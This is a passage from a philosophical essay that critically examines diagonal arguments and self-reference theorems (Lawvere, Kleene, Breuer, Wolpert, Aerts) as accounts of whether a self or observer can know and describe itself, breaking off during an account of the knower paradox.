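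Spivack's account of Lawvere is mistaken too. He credits Lawvere with proving that in any cartesian closed category "any endomorphism with a point has a fixed point", but he leaves out the condition that there is a complete table. Without that condition the statement is false. Sets and functions form a cartesian closed category, and the function that exchanges 0 and 1 is an endomorphism (an arrow from an object to itself) of a set with two points, but it has no fixed point.

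Spivack also claims that his result is "strictly more general" than Lawvere's because it needs only types and functions, not a cartesian closed category. But Lawvere stated a version that needs only products, and Kauffman notes that the construction works in any category with products and a terminal object (the object called 1 in the previous section). The types and functions of Lean form such a category. Spivack's result is therefore a case of Lawvere's, read in the direction that starts from a flip and concludes that a row is missing. Spivack also identifies the missing row, but it can already be read off the second line of Lawvere's proof.

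Spivack calls self-description "possible and valuable" in *Fixed Laws, Permanent Openness*, another post on his site, and says that only total self-exhaustion is impossible. His argument for elusiveness depends on a further claim, in Reflexive Reality's *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem*, that the missing function is the content a model would need to represent itself completely.

### Is the missing row the subject?

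Spencer-Brown's remark supplies no flip, but the other attempts can go into one table.

| Attempt | Rows and columns | Values | Flip | Missing row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, using Gödel's theorem | Formulas, and the numbers they apply to | True, false | Negation | "Formula x does not hold of x" |
| Rickles, recast as a table | Acts of knowing | 1 (known), 0 (not known) | Exchange of 1 and 0 | An act that knows every act |
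| Svozil | Items in a system | Any set with a flip | The switch δ | The assignment u |
| Reflexive Reality | States of a system | Representations | The function f | Every self-entry, altered by f |

Only Rickles's missing row looks like a knower, and it would be an all-knowing one. The ordinary candidates for the subject are the items themselves, and each has a row, a column and an entry about itself, E(a, a), in the table. The table leaves out a function that somebody builds by collecting these diagonal entries and changing every one.

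Spivack holds that this function is something the system needs to know about itself. But the function depends on which flip we choose, and with the three values yes, no and undefined there are eight flips. If a state's entry about itself is yes, some flips change it to no and others change it to undefined. Nothing about the system makes any one of the resulting functions the truth about it. If the self-entries are already correct, all of the functions are false.

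The missing row also has no special connection with self-application. The table from the previous section has rows 011, 110 and 000, and its flipped diagonal is 101. We can get the same row without using any entry in which an item represents itself. Item 2's entry about item 0, item 0's entry about item 1 and item 1's entry about item 2 are 0, 1 and 0, and flipping them gives 101. The other four ways of pairing rows with columns yield 111, 001, 010 and 100, which are all the other patterns that the table lacks.

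The gap is also as large when the three rows represent three states of some other system, since flipping along any pairing still gives a pattern missing from the rows. An argument for elusiveness needs something that is missing only in one's own case, and the construction does not provide that.

A defender of the logical reading can concede all this, agree that nobody should have looked for the subject among the rows, and reply that the two absences still have the same form. The eye is missing from its own visual field, but someone else can see it. Similarly, the flipped diagonal is missing from its own table but is easy to write down outside it. Spivack's *On Reflexive Reality* uses this idea to explain why an outsider may notice facts about a system that stay hidden from the system itself. The diagonal argument would then be a mathematical model of having a standpoint, in which the gap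 is unavoidable from within but is no obstacle to an outsider.

I think this is the best reply available, and half of it is right. The pattern 101 is missing only relative to one table. If we treat the friend's notebook as a table, it will also have a missing pattern, just as her eye is missing from her own view.

But the friend supplies something different in each case. When she looks at the eye, she sees the thing that was doing the looking. The 101 she writes down is a pattern, which is not one of the three items and may be false of all of them.

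The two gaps are also opposite in structure. In a table whose rows and columns are positions in space, each entry can give the direction from the row's position to the column's. Only the diagonal entries are blank, because there is no direction from a point to itself. The unseen eye is a blank on this diagonal. Lawvere's argument needs a diagonal that is filled in, since otherwise there is nothing to flip. When a universal program never finishes on a diagonal entry, that entry is blank, and the blank prevents a contradiction. So the unseen eye is not an instance of the diagonal argument, and a theorem about flipped diagonals does not explain it.

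### A recorder outside and inside

Counting is the easiest way to see the effect of moving from outside to inside. If a property is any assignment of yes or no to each state, a machine with three states has 2³ = 8 properties. A recorder outside the machine has a dial with eight labels, enough to give each property its own.

If the recorder counts as part of the system, a state of the whole consists of a machine state and a dial position, so there are 3 × 8 = 24 states and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 properties. The eight labels can name about one in two million of these. Even if every state of the whole served as a label, there would be labels for only 24 properties.

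A bigger dial doesn't help. A dial with 16,777,216 labels would have enough for every property of the old system, but the new system would have 50,331,648 states and 2 to the power 50,331,648 properties. In general, attaching a dial with k labels to this machine gives a system with 3k states and 2³ᵏ properties, which is always more than k.

Counting shows that most properties have no label, and the diagonal argument gives an example. Let the whole have property D when the property named by the current label does not hold of the current state. Suppose label r named D. With the dial at r, the whole would have D if and only if it did not. So no label names D under this assignment of labels. A friend can still name D, for example by calling it "mislabelled". We can also give one of the eight labels to D, but the new assignment will have its own unnamed property, defined in the same way.

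Any particular property can therefore have a name, but the properties can't all have names at once. Most of the 16,777,216 are arbitrary lists of states, such as being in state 2, 7 or 19. A woman can know that she is tired, or that she is the one who is tired, without having a separate name for every set of her possible brain states.

Despite the count, the recorder can represent the system's present state. Suppose a linkage turns the dial to 1, 2 or 3 whenever the machine enters the state with that number. The whole system can then occupy only three of its 24 states, and the dial's position shows which one it is in, dial included. If the linkage slips and the machine moves freely, each dial position leaves three possibilities open. This limits what the recorder can represent, but the limitation is separate from the shortage of names, and a better linkage removes it.

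The recorder can also represent itself. Label 8 could name the property "the dial is at 8", which holds in three of the 24 states, or the property of being a state of this system, which holds in all of them. Neither choice leads to a contradiction, because neither involves a flip.

The requirement that a label name a property at a single moment also matters. Eight dial positions in a row can spell 8⁸ = 16,777,216 words, one for each property of the 24 states. A sealed, deterministic system can't produce all these words because it has only 24 starting states, but someone turning the dial by hand could spell any of them in eight moves.

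### Kauffman's self as a fixed point

Kauffman uses the same mathematics to look at what self-reference produces, whereas the writers above look for what it excludes.

His basic operation expands a name. If "A" is the name of a text A, then E"A" refers to A"A", the text followed by its own name. If the text is the expansion operator E itself, then E"E" refers to E"E", so the expression refers to itself.

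Kauffman also reads E as a universal building machine. Given a blueprint "X", it builds X and attaches a copy of the blueprint. Given its own blueprint, it builds another builder with a copy of that blueprint attached. The machine uses the blueprint twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy, so the blueprint doesn't need to contain a picture of itself, which would need to contain another picture, and so on without end.

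The same operation works in arithmetic. Kauffman describes a small language with seven symbols and gives each a digit: 1 for "(", 2 for ")", 3 for "~" (not), 4 for "P" (printable), 5 for "x", 6 for a counting stroke and 7 for "#". The formula ~P(#x) then has the number 341752. The operation # takes a formula's number, replaces x in the formula with that many strokes, and returns the number of the new formula. If we replace x in ~P(#x) with 341,752 strokes, the new formula means that the formula with a certain number is unprintable. That number is 3417, followed by 341,752 sixes and a final 2. The new formula has this same number, so it means that it is itself unprintable.

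Kauffman then suggests that the first-person "I" works like the expansion operator applied to its own name, which he writes as I = I"I". He quotes the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster: "I am the observed relation between myself and observing myself." On this view the self is a fixed point, the stable result of self-reference, and is not elusive.

The theorem permits this story as readily as the other. If the table has a row for g applied to the diagonal, the entry that this row has about itself is a fixed point of g. Kauffman's example uses the values 0, 1 and J, where J means indeterminate and negation leaves J unchanged. A table with these values can have a row for the negated diagonal, and that row's entry about itself must be J. Self-reference then produces a definite value and no contradiction. (Other functions on three values are still flips, so this works only if negation is the one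 we care about.)

But a fixed point is not a subject, and neither is a missing row. In this example the fixed point is the value "indeterminate", and in Scott's model it is the empty set for the program that exchanges yes and no. If g leaves every value unchanged, *every* value is a fixed point, and something other than the theorem has to pick out a self from among them.

Kauffman partly acknowledges the difficulty when he says that "I" alone does not refer to itself, and that anyone can say "I am the one who says I". The equation I = I"I" is the same whoever is speaking, so it can't determine who a particular "I" refers to. A street map is a simpler example. If someone lays a map of a city flat on the ground inside that city, exactly one point on the map lies directly over the place it shows. This fixed point could be labelled "you are here", but "you" would not refer to anyone until somebody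 read the map.

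## Observers that measure or predict the system they belong to

Several physicists and philosophers have studied embedded observers, which are part of the system they measure or predict, instead of using the analogies of the eye and the map in its own city. A map shows where things are but does not find anything out. An embedded observer starts with a question and ends with an answer, so theorems about it come closer to describing a knowing subject than the tables above do.

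### A machine that predicts itself

In "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950), Karl Popper argued against an idea that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could predict the whole future because it knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything. Popper treated the intellect as a calculating machine inside the world and argued that it could not answer every question about its own future in advance, even if all its parts obeyed classical physics. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, counts this argument among the earliest applications of self-reference to physical systems. Takács, who writes about it in connection with free will, reports that Popper derived it from Gödel's work.

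One obstacle for such a machine is time. If it predicts by simulating itself, and every simulated step takes at least one real step, it cannot finish simulating the next thousand steps before they are over. Some machines can avoid this limit by using a shortcut. A clock with a small calculator attached can correctly print where its hands will be in a hundred years, because they go round in a cycle.

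A prediction may also affect what it predicts. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to the machine's printer, so that at noon the lamp lights if the machine has predicted "off" and stays dark if it has predicted "on". Whatever the machine prints will be wrong, however fast it is. This is the same problem as the painter's in the previous section. It becomes easy if the engineer cuts the wire. Even with the wire in place, she can write a correct prediction in a notebook, because the lamp does not respond to the notebook.

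When the machine prints "on" and the lamp stays dark, both events follow from fixed laws without any contradiction. The description of a machine that has this wiring *and* predicts its lamp correctly is contradictory, much like the description of the village barber. The lamp therefore does not support Takács's conclusion that scientific determinism is "internally self-contradictory".

According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper also held that nobody within the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. If a mathematician could write out today the proof she will find next year, she would already have found it. Here too, partial prediction is still possible, since she may correctly predict that somebody will prove a particular conjecture within ten years.

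### Predictions told to the person they are about

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, asked what happens when a person hears a prediction of their own behavior. Suppose a physiologist predicts from a brain scan that a woman will order tea, and seals the prediction in an envelope. The prediction may well be right. But if she opens the envelope before ordering, her brain is no longer in the state that the scan recorded, and the prediction may fail even if she doesn't want to defy it.

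Some announced predictions can be reliable. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticises an earlier writer, apparently MacKay, for claiming that a prediction cannot "account for the effect of the narrator's learning that prediction". He replies that engineers routinely account for such effects, and mentions adaptive control theory.

Let r(p) be what someone does after hearing the prediction p. An announced prediction is correct when r(p) = p, that is, when p is a fixed point of r. Suppose a guest who hears that he will stay at a party for p minutes stays for 90 − p/2 minutes. If the host predicts 80 minutes, the guest stays for only 50, but a prediction of 60 is correct. If the woman in the café always orders whichever drink the physiologist did not announce, r swaps tea and coffee and has no fixed point, so no announcement can be correct.

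MacKay concluded that even the announcement of 60 minutes is correct only if the guest takes it in and responds as the formula describes. If he refuses to believe it and stays for 90, he has not made a mistake about a fact that was already settled for him. An onlooker who knows how the guest will react has no such option, and is simply right or wrong about how long he stays. One's own case therefore differs from a neighbour's, which it did not in the diagonal arguments of the previous section. The difference arises because the prediction reaches the person it is about, and it concerns what he will *do*, though he may be perfectly aware of himself throughout.

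### An observer with one bit

While Popper and MacKay were concerned with the future, Breuer (1995) proves in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random.

Let S be the set of states of the whole system and O the set of states of the observer. Each state s in S determines a state R(s) in O, which describes the observer and ignores everything else. Mayburov (2000), in *QUANTUM MEASUREMENTS, INFORMATION AND DUAL STATES REPRESENTATIONS*, explains that a measurement from inside has to leave its result in the observer's own state, so the observer cannot distinguish s from s′ if R(s) = R(s′). The proof is then complete if two different states s and s′ satisfy this equation. *Quantum Information and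 Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that such a pair exists in the classical case because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole.

If a system consists of three bits, o, a and b, and the observer is the bit o, the system has eight states and the observer has two.

| Observer's bit | States of the whole with that bit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
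| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |

If the observer measures a by copying it, o becomes equal to a. The whole system must then be in one of the four states 000, 001, 110 and 111, and a reading of 0 leaves two of them possible, 000 and 001. The observer could then copy b, but that would overwrite its record of a.

A larger observer can distinguish more states, but not all of them while it remains only part of the system. With two of the three bits, it has four readings for eight states. With all three, it is the whole system. If it adds a bit from outside, the system containing it also grows by one bit. In general, if an observer has k of a system's n bits, each of its readings corresponds to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states of the whole system.

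This proof needs only a map that sends two states to one, as when two different photographs shrink to the same thumbnail. It does not use a diagonal argument, in which an item is applied to itself and the result is flipped. A one-bit observer outside the three-bit system would also fail to distinguish its eight states. Being inside makes a difference only because an outside observer can acquire two more bits and then distinguish all eight.

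The argument depends on the premise that the system can be in two states that differ only outside the observer. If some law keeps all three bits equal, 000 and 111 are the only possible states, so R is one-to-one and the observer's bit determines the state of the whole system. Being part of a system therefore does not by itself prevent an observer from knowing that system's exact state.

The observer in the table distinguishes its own two states perfectly, since they are its two readings, but it cannot determine a and b. The theorem therefore leaves the observer ignorant of its surroundings. The elusiveness thesis needs the opposite result, because on that thesis the self is less available than its surroundings.

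In quantum theory, when an observer measures a particle in a superposition of two states, an outside physicist describes observer and particle together as a superposition of two recorded outcomes. If she then describes the observer alone, the description is the same as if one outcome had occurred and she didn't know which. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, concludes that a measuring apparatus cannot determine which of these situations it is in, and may systematically mistake one for the other. Mayburov objects that in any single run where one outcome has occurred, the apparatus holds one definite record, so its state differs from the blend of both records and the theorem does not apply. This dispute does not affect the three-bit example.

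### Properties that an observer cannot observe in itself

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts 2018, though Szangolies dates it to 2005) does use a diagonal argument. Let o(s, m) be the answer, yes or no, that an observer in state m gives when it examines a system in state s. A property is classical if the system's state always determines whether the system has it. An observer in state m perfectly observes such a property if o(s, m) is yes for exactly those states s in which the system has the property.

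Aerts also requires that, for any state m that observes a classical property perfectly, the observer have another state, α(m), that yields the opposite outcome for every s. His reason is that we learn nothing from an outcome that would have been the same without the property.

His theorem is that no observer can perfectly observe all of its own properties. In particular, it cannot perfectly observe its own perfectness, which is the property of observing some given property perfectly. In the proof, the observer examines itself, so the relevant entries are o(m, m), and it is assumed to observe its own perfectness perfectly. By the reversal requirement, it has a state in which it answers "no, not perfect" about itself. If this answer is correct, the observer has just made a perfect observation, so the answer should have been yes.

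A very small observer shows what the proof depends on. It has two states, and it examines either itself or a duplicate.

| Observer's state | Answer about m₁ | Answer about m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | yes | no |
| m₂ | no | yes |

If the top row gives answers to "is it in m₁?" and the bottom row gives answers to "is it in m₂?", all four answers are correct, and each row reverses the other. Only m₁ perfectly observes the property of being in m₁, so the top row also correctly shows which states observe that property perfectly. A yes from m₂ answers the opposite question, so there is no contradiction. Aerts derives a contradiction by checking the answer from α(m) against the *original* question.

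Aerts requires the observer to be right whatever state it is in, because an observer that examines itself cannot move into a more suitable state without changing the thing it examines. If the observer must answer "is it in m₁?" in both of its states, both rows have to read "yes, no", and neither reverses the other. Aerts also requires a reversal for each state. An observer can meet either requirement but not both, so perfect self-observation is impossible here.

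These doubts don't affect a simpler result. Aerts counts an observer's answer as one of the observer's own properties, and no observer can correctly answer yes or no to the question "is your answer to this question no?" He allows that real observers may be right with high probability, and that a second observer can check whether the first was perfect, but the second will have an unobservable property of its own.

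He also sees his result as agreeing with Breuer's, which he describes as showing that an observer cannot distinguish some of its own states. But Breuer's theorem is about states of the system that contains the observer, and the one-bit observer can distinguish its own two states.

### Inference devices

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert built a theory around the case where an observer must answer a question about its own answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the clearest version. Wolpert noticed that observing, predicting, remembering and controlling share a structure. In each, something is set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the world and later holds the answer.

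Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function X gives the way the device is set up in each history, including which question it is considering.
- The conclusion function Y gives the answer it ends up with, which is 1 for yes or −1 for no. Both answers must occur in some history.

The device and its user are part of the universe, so a history settles both X and Y.

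Let Γ be any function on U with at least two values, such as the weather at noon. For each value γ there is the question of whether Γ has that value. Write δ_γ(Γ(u)) for the correct answer in history u, again 1 or −1. The device *weakly infers* Γ if for every γ there is a setup x such that

Y(u) = δ_γ(Γ(u)) for every history u with X(u) = x.

In words, for each question about Γ, some setup x of the device guarantees a correct answer. A device meets this definition even if x was a setup for some other question and the answers are right by accident. This makes an impossibility result stronger, because it rules out even accidental success.

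Wolpert illustrates the theory with a grid of coloured particles. A two-by-two grid is large enough, and the example is easier to follow if the devices are two people, Anna and Ben. The universe has four possible histories.

| History | Anna's setup | Anna's conclusion | Ben's setup | Ben's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| b | 1 | no | 2 | no |
| c | 2 | no | 1 | yes |
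| d | 2 | yes | 2 | no |

Anna weakly infers Ben's conclusion. With setup 1, their conclusions agree in histories a and b, so she correctly answers "is Ben's conclusion yes?" With setup 2, their conclusions disagree in histories c and d, so she correctly answers "is Ben's conclusion no?"

She cannot infer her own conclusion. With any setup, she correctly answers "is my conclusion yes?" But to answer "is my conclusion no?" correctly, she would need a setup with which she concludes yes exactly when she concludes no. The same proof shows that every device fails to infer at least one function, its own conclusion. If Γ is Y, one of the two questions requires Y(u) = −Y(u), which is false for both 1 and −1.

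In this small universe, fourteen yes/no functions on the four histories take both values, and Anna infers only two of them, Ben's conclusion and its reverse. Ben infers nothing, because his setup fixes his conclusion, and Wolpert proves that a device whose setup fixes its conclusion needs more than two setups to infer anything.

Wolpert's other main theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, as in the table. If two such devices could weakly infer each other, Anna would have a setup that guarantees Y = Y′, where Y′ is Ben's conclusion, and Ben would have one that guarantees Y′ = −Y. Some history contains both setups, and in that history Y = Y′ = −Y, which is impossible. So in a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can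 infer all the rest.

The result depends on the setups being independent. If Ben keeps his conclusions but shares Anna's switch, so that his setup is 1 in a and b and 2 in c and d, then each of them infers the other's conclusion. Ben infers Anna's because his answers agree with hers in a and b and are the reverse in c and d.

These proofs use no physics, so they hold for any laws of nature and any amount of computing power. They hold even if somebody gives the device the correct answer beforehand, or if it answers after the event, because the problem arises from the conclusion it finally reaches. Wolpert takes this to refute Laplace "in a limited sense". His example is a computer in a deterministic universe that answers at some time before noon. H is the set of states the universe can be in at noon if the computer's display read yes at that earlier time. The computer is asked whether the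 universe will be outside H at noon. If different histories never merge into one, the universe will be outside H exactly when the computer does not answer yes, so the question amounts to "is your answer no?" The computer cannot answer this correctly, but it might still predict every eclipse.

Wolpert proves that for any function on U there is some device that infers it, so if one device cannot infer a function, another can. Combining several devices under an overseer that picks the right one for each question does not remove the limit, because the combination is itself a device and cannot infer its own conclusion.

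Wolpert says that his devices cannot refer to themselves, and the table is consistent with this, since it contains numbers and answers but no device's description of itself. Anna and Ben also need not be two people. Ben's columns could record how Anna approached a question yesterday and what she concluded, in which case today's Anna reliably infers her own earlier conclusion. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that she can report, in a single yes or no, the opposite of that same yes or no.

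### Measurements as programs

Szangolies applies Lawvere's theorem to measurement. He starts with a system with a set of states, and counts every subset of the states as a property. Being liquid, for example, is the set of states in which the substance is liquid. He assumes that each property has a measurement, which gives 1 if the system has the property and 0 if it doesn't. He also assumes that each measurement has a program that computes its result for every state.

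If the programs and the states are numbered, we can write f(j, k) for the output of program j for state k. The function g(k) = 1 − f(k, k) picks out a set of states, so on these assumptions some program computes it. If this is program n, then f(n, n) = 1 − f(n, n), which is impossible because every output is 0 or 1. Szangolies concludes that there is a measurement whose results no program can compute. He connects this with quantum mechanics, where even the best possible knowledge of a system's state does not determine the outcome of every further measurement.

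The contradiction shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, and we can choose which to reject without appealing to physics. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem guarantees more subsets of states than programs. Most of these subsets are arbitrary collections that no instrument tests, so a physicist can deny that each has a measurement. If we count as properties only the sets whose membership some program can always decide, every property has a program by definition. But g is then no longer a property, for the same reason that a language whose programs always halt omits some functions.

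If there are only finitely many states, every property has a program, which can look up the answer in a list. A system with two states has four properties, with the results 00, 01, 10 and 11, and four programs to match, in that order. The diagonal reaches only the first two programs and gives 01. Flipping it gives 10, which is program 3, but there is no third state on which program 3 could produce a contradiction. The argument therefore needs at least as many states as programs. Szangolies's illustration, a "toy bit" that the physicist Robert Spekkens invented to imitate quantum behaviour, has only four states. Observers cannot learn a toy bit's exact state because Spekkens's theory includes a separate principle that limits what they can know.

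Szangolies also asks what happens if someone performs the measurement g on state n. He reasons that the measurement must change the state, as measurements do in quantum mechanics, because the state is incompatible with both results. However, n was the number of the program for g, and the proof showed that no such program exists, so there is no state n to change. Szangolies also rejects the reply that the measurement gives no result, because this would be a third outcome. As with programs that never finish, the lack of a result counts as an outcome only if something can detect it.

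Even if one grants all its assumptions, the theorem does not involve an embedded observer. The states belong to the measured system and the programs to whoever measures it, and neither the system nor the measurer has to be part of the other. The theorem concerns which sets a computer can recognise. A complete list of the facts might still exist. Szangolies mentions Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which every particle has a full set of properties, although on his account no program could produce them.

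### Would a thermometer do?

Breuer's theorem limits exact knowledge of a whole state. The results about the lamp, the contrary customer and Anna's conclusion limit outputs. An output cannot be correct if it would have to be its own opposite to be correct. Aerts states a limit on knowledge of one's own state, but proves it by reversing outputs.

The two limits are independent. In the three-bit system whose law keeps all the bits equal, the observer's bit reveals the exact state of the whole, so Breuer's limit does not apply. But if 1 means yes and 0 means no, the bit's value still cannot be a correct answer to "is your bit 0?" Conversely, when all eight states are allowed, the observer's bit reveals very little about the whole, but its value is always a correct answer to "is your bit 1?"

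Neither limit requires a mind. An ordinary thermometer in a closed room can read 20 degrees while the air molecules are in any of countless arrangements, so it cannot distinguish all the states of the room that contains it. The thermometer becomes an inference device if we add a lamp that lights when the room is warm and a switch that makes it light when the room is cold instead. The switch is the setup and the lamp is the conclusion. This device weakly infers whether the room is warm, but it fails to infer its own lamp for the same reason that Anna fails. Wolpert gives a similar example with "inanimate" hardware and no scientist. Mayburov goes further and treats a single atom as a simple observer. MacKay's effect also has a counterpart in a weather station whose display warms its own sensor.

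Some authors try to separate knowing from merely responding. Wolpert objects that under a standard definition of knowledge, a rock on the moon could "know" whether it is in sunlight, because sunlight affects its temperature. He therefore requires that a knower be able to answer questions about what it knows. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) discusses a theorem by the physicist Časlav Brukner and concludes that mere correlation is not knowledge, so a single quantum bit does not count as an observer in a strong sense. The systems that do count have stable, distinguishable records, and they include measuring instruments as well as people. Neither proposal excludes a well-made thermometer with enough switches and a memory.

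The theorems apply to people as well as instruments, but their proofs do not depend on whatever distinguishes a subject from an instrument. A thermometer has no first-person perspective from which anything could elude it, yet the theorems place the same limits on it as on a person. It cannot determine the exact state of the rest of the room, and it cannot use its own lamp to report correctly that the lamp is off.

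## What a system can describe and know about itself

Neither the thermometer with its lamp nor Wolpert's inference devices contain a description of themselves, and it may seem that no system could contain a complete description of itself. A complete drawing of a house, hung in the hall of that house, would have to show the hall with the drawing in it. That smaller drawing would have to show a still smaller one, and so on, and no sheet of paper has room for them all.

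But the architect can avoid the problem by drawing everything except the sheet and writing at the bottom, "A copy of this sheet hangs in the hall." The house then contains everything a builder would need to put up an identical house, with the same drawing in its hall. Similarly, a computer program can have a self-description, meaning a complete text or code of a system that is available to that system.

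### Programs that obtain their own text

This program, in the language Python, prints exactly its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. In the template, %r marks a blank for a piece of text in quotation marks, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign. The second line fills the blank with the template itself and prints the result. The output is "s = ", the template in quotation marks, a line break and print(s % s), which together make up the whole program.

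The program contains a quotation of a shorter text and a rule for producing the program's whole text from that shorter one. It couldn't quote its whole text, because the quotation alone would be as long as the program, which also contains other things.

A program can also do other things with its text. This one counts its own characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

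It prints 50, which is right, since the first line has 32 characters, the second has 17, and the line break between them counts as one.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for any task a program can perform. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the result, known as Kleene's second recursion theorem, as follows. For every program p with two inputs there is a program p* with one input such that, for every input d,

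p*(d) = p(p*, d).

So a programmer can write p as if someone were going to supply the program's own text as the first input, and the theorem provides a program that works without that input.

The proof uses a specialiser, which is a program that builds a fixed first input into another program. If q takes two inputs, then spec(q, v) is a program with one input that gives q(v, d) when it runs on d. The specialiser has only clerical work to do. It deletes the instruction to read the first input and inserts a line that sets it to v. The proof then takes three steps:

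1. Let r be the program with r(q, d) = p(spec(q, q), d).
2. Let p* = spec(r, r).
3. Then p*(d) = r(r, d) = p(spec(r, r), d) = p(p*, d).

Step 1 uses q twice, as Lawvere's proof uses x twice. Yanofsky derives a version of Kleene's theorem from the same scheme as Cantor's theorem and the halting problem. In his table, programs label the rows and columns, and the values are the functions that programs compute. The altered diagonal is one of the rows, so the scheme yields a fixed point, and with it a program that prints its own description. The theorem that people cite to show that self-representation must fail can therefore also be used to construct complete self-descriptions.

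The recipe needs very little computing power. Jones carries it out in TINY, a language without tests or loops in which every program finishes in a fixed time. He also describes a language whose designers added a symbol for the text of the running program to make programs faster. With Kleene's construction, their program for the factorial of n made an interpreter interpret itself at n levels, and the running time grew exponentially.

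One of Jones's examples is a program that recognises itself. It prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. However, it recognises only its text, which every copy of the program shares.

### Using a description twice

The mathematician John von Neumann solved the corresponding problem for machines. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, recalls earlier arguments that no physical system could make an extra copy of itself without destroying itself. Von Neumann's machine has three parts:

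- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and attaches the new description to the new machine.

This machine reproduces itself when given a description of its own three parts, just as Kauffman's builder does with its blueprint. The description need not include itself, because the copier supplies the second copy. Living cells also use a description twice, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. The self-printing program uses its template both as the layout of the output and as the text that goes into the blank.

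Wolpert considers von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's earlier one, which von Neumann did not cite.

### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert uses Kleene's theorem to show that a running machine can, in a sense, describe its current state, including whatever is in its memory, as well as its program. A sceptic could otherwise object that the text of a program is only a plan, and that a complete description should also cover the machine's state.

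He divides a universe into a computer and its environment and lets both change in discrete steps under fixed rules. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole at step t if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. Wolpert assumes that some program can compute g. He also assumes that the computer can run any program, has memory that can grow as needed, and can read the starting state of its environment. For a fixed t, Kleene's theorem then provides a program n* with

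n*(w) = g(t, w, n*) for every w.

If the computer starts with n*, it will eventually stop and output the exact state of the universe at step t, including the computer's own state at that step.

The word "was" matters because Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes later than t. If it finished by then, its memory at step t would consist of descriptions of both the environment and that same memory. In the encodings Wolpert allows, the memory would have to be longer than itself. A record of an *earlier* state avoids this problem.

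In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer reads the starting state of its environment, counts up to t while doing nothing else, records its own state, and only then works out the environment's state at step t. Wolpert calls this a mild type of cheating, but it meets his definition.

The result is compatible with Breuer's theorem, which concerns the present state of the whole. When the computer finishes, its memory records the state of the universe at step t, but not the universe's complete present state.

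Wolpert's examples do not support his claim that people in such a universe would have an infinite regress of copies, one inside another. In the example with the counter, the computer has only counted by step t, so the state it describes contains no simulation. In another, the computer works out one state of the universe after another, and each contains a record of an earlier one, so the nesting ends at the first step.

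He does not claim that our universe meets his assumptions, and he asks whether the quantum rule against copying unknown states would prevent exact self-simulation. He also suggests that if we define conscious experience as thinking about one's own thinking, a modified version of his result would show that conscious experience is formally possible. But a program that counts its own characters does something a little like thinking about its own thinking, which is a reason to doubt the definition.

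Some systems can therefore contain their own complete description, if a description is something from which one could rebuild the system. With enough memory, a system can also contain a complete record of one of its past states. But no finite text is long enough to include a quotation of the entire text as one of its parts, and no memory is large enough to spell out its own present contents in full and hold something else as well. Even this limit applies only when everything must be spelled out, since a memory could hold a description of the environment and add "the rest is what you are reading", as the architect did.

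### From the text to what it does

A program with its own text may still be unable to work out what it will do. The halting problem is one example, and Rice's theorem extends it to every property of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. (The length of the text is not a property of behaviour, and a program can easily count its own characters.)

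Yanofsky derives Rice's theorem from Kleene's. Suppose, for example, that a program could decide whether any given program prints 0 on every input. We could then write a second program that obtains its own text and submits it to the decider. If the answer is yes, the second program prints 1 on every input, and if the answer is no, it prints 0 on every input. Either way, the decider is wrong. The second program needs its own text to do this, so this proof that behaviour is undecidable relies on successful self-description.

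Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It does not prevent any particular program from giving a correct answer about itself, since a program can print "I stop after this sentence" and then stop. The theorem also does not make a system's own program harder for it to analyse than another system's program.

Wolpert overlooks the difference between a general method and a particular case when he applies the theorem to universes. He shows that no procedure can pick out all the universes that simulate themselves up to some time but not beyond it, and concludes that we can never be sure that we don't live in one. But somebody might prove that a particular universe isn't one of them, just as a programmer can prove that a particular program halts although no program can decide halting in general.

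### The knower paradox

Logic sets a stricter limit on what a knower can know about its own knowledge. The logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the argument for this limit in 1960. They arrived at it through the surprise examination puzzle, in which a teacher announces an examination on a day that the pupils will not know in advance. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) presents their paradox as the version of the puzzle with zero days, which has no examination, only a sentence about whether somebody knows that very sentence.

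Let K(⌜φ⌝) mean that Ada knows the sentence φ, where ⌜φ⌝ is the code number of φ. K is a predicate of code numbers, like "is even". Gödel's diagonal lemma, which Yanofsky also derives from his scheme, states that for any formula E(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence C that arithmetic proves equivalent to E(⌜C⌝). If E(x) is "Ada does not know x", the lemma gives a sentence S that amounts to "Ada does not know this sentence".

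The paradox uses three principles about Ada's knowledge:

- Factivity: if Ada knows φ, then φ is true. In symbols, K(⌜φ⌝) → φ.
- Known factivity: Ada knows every instance of factivity. In symbols, K(⌜K(⌜φ⌝) → φ⌝).
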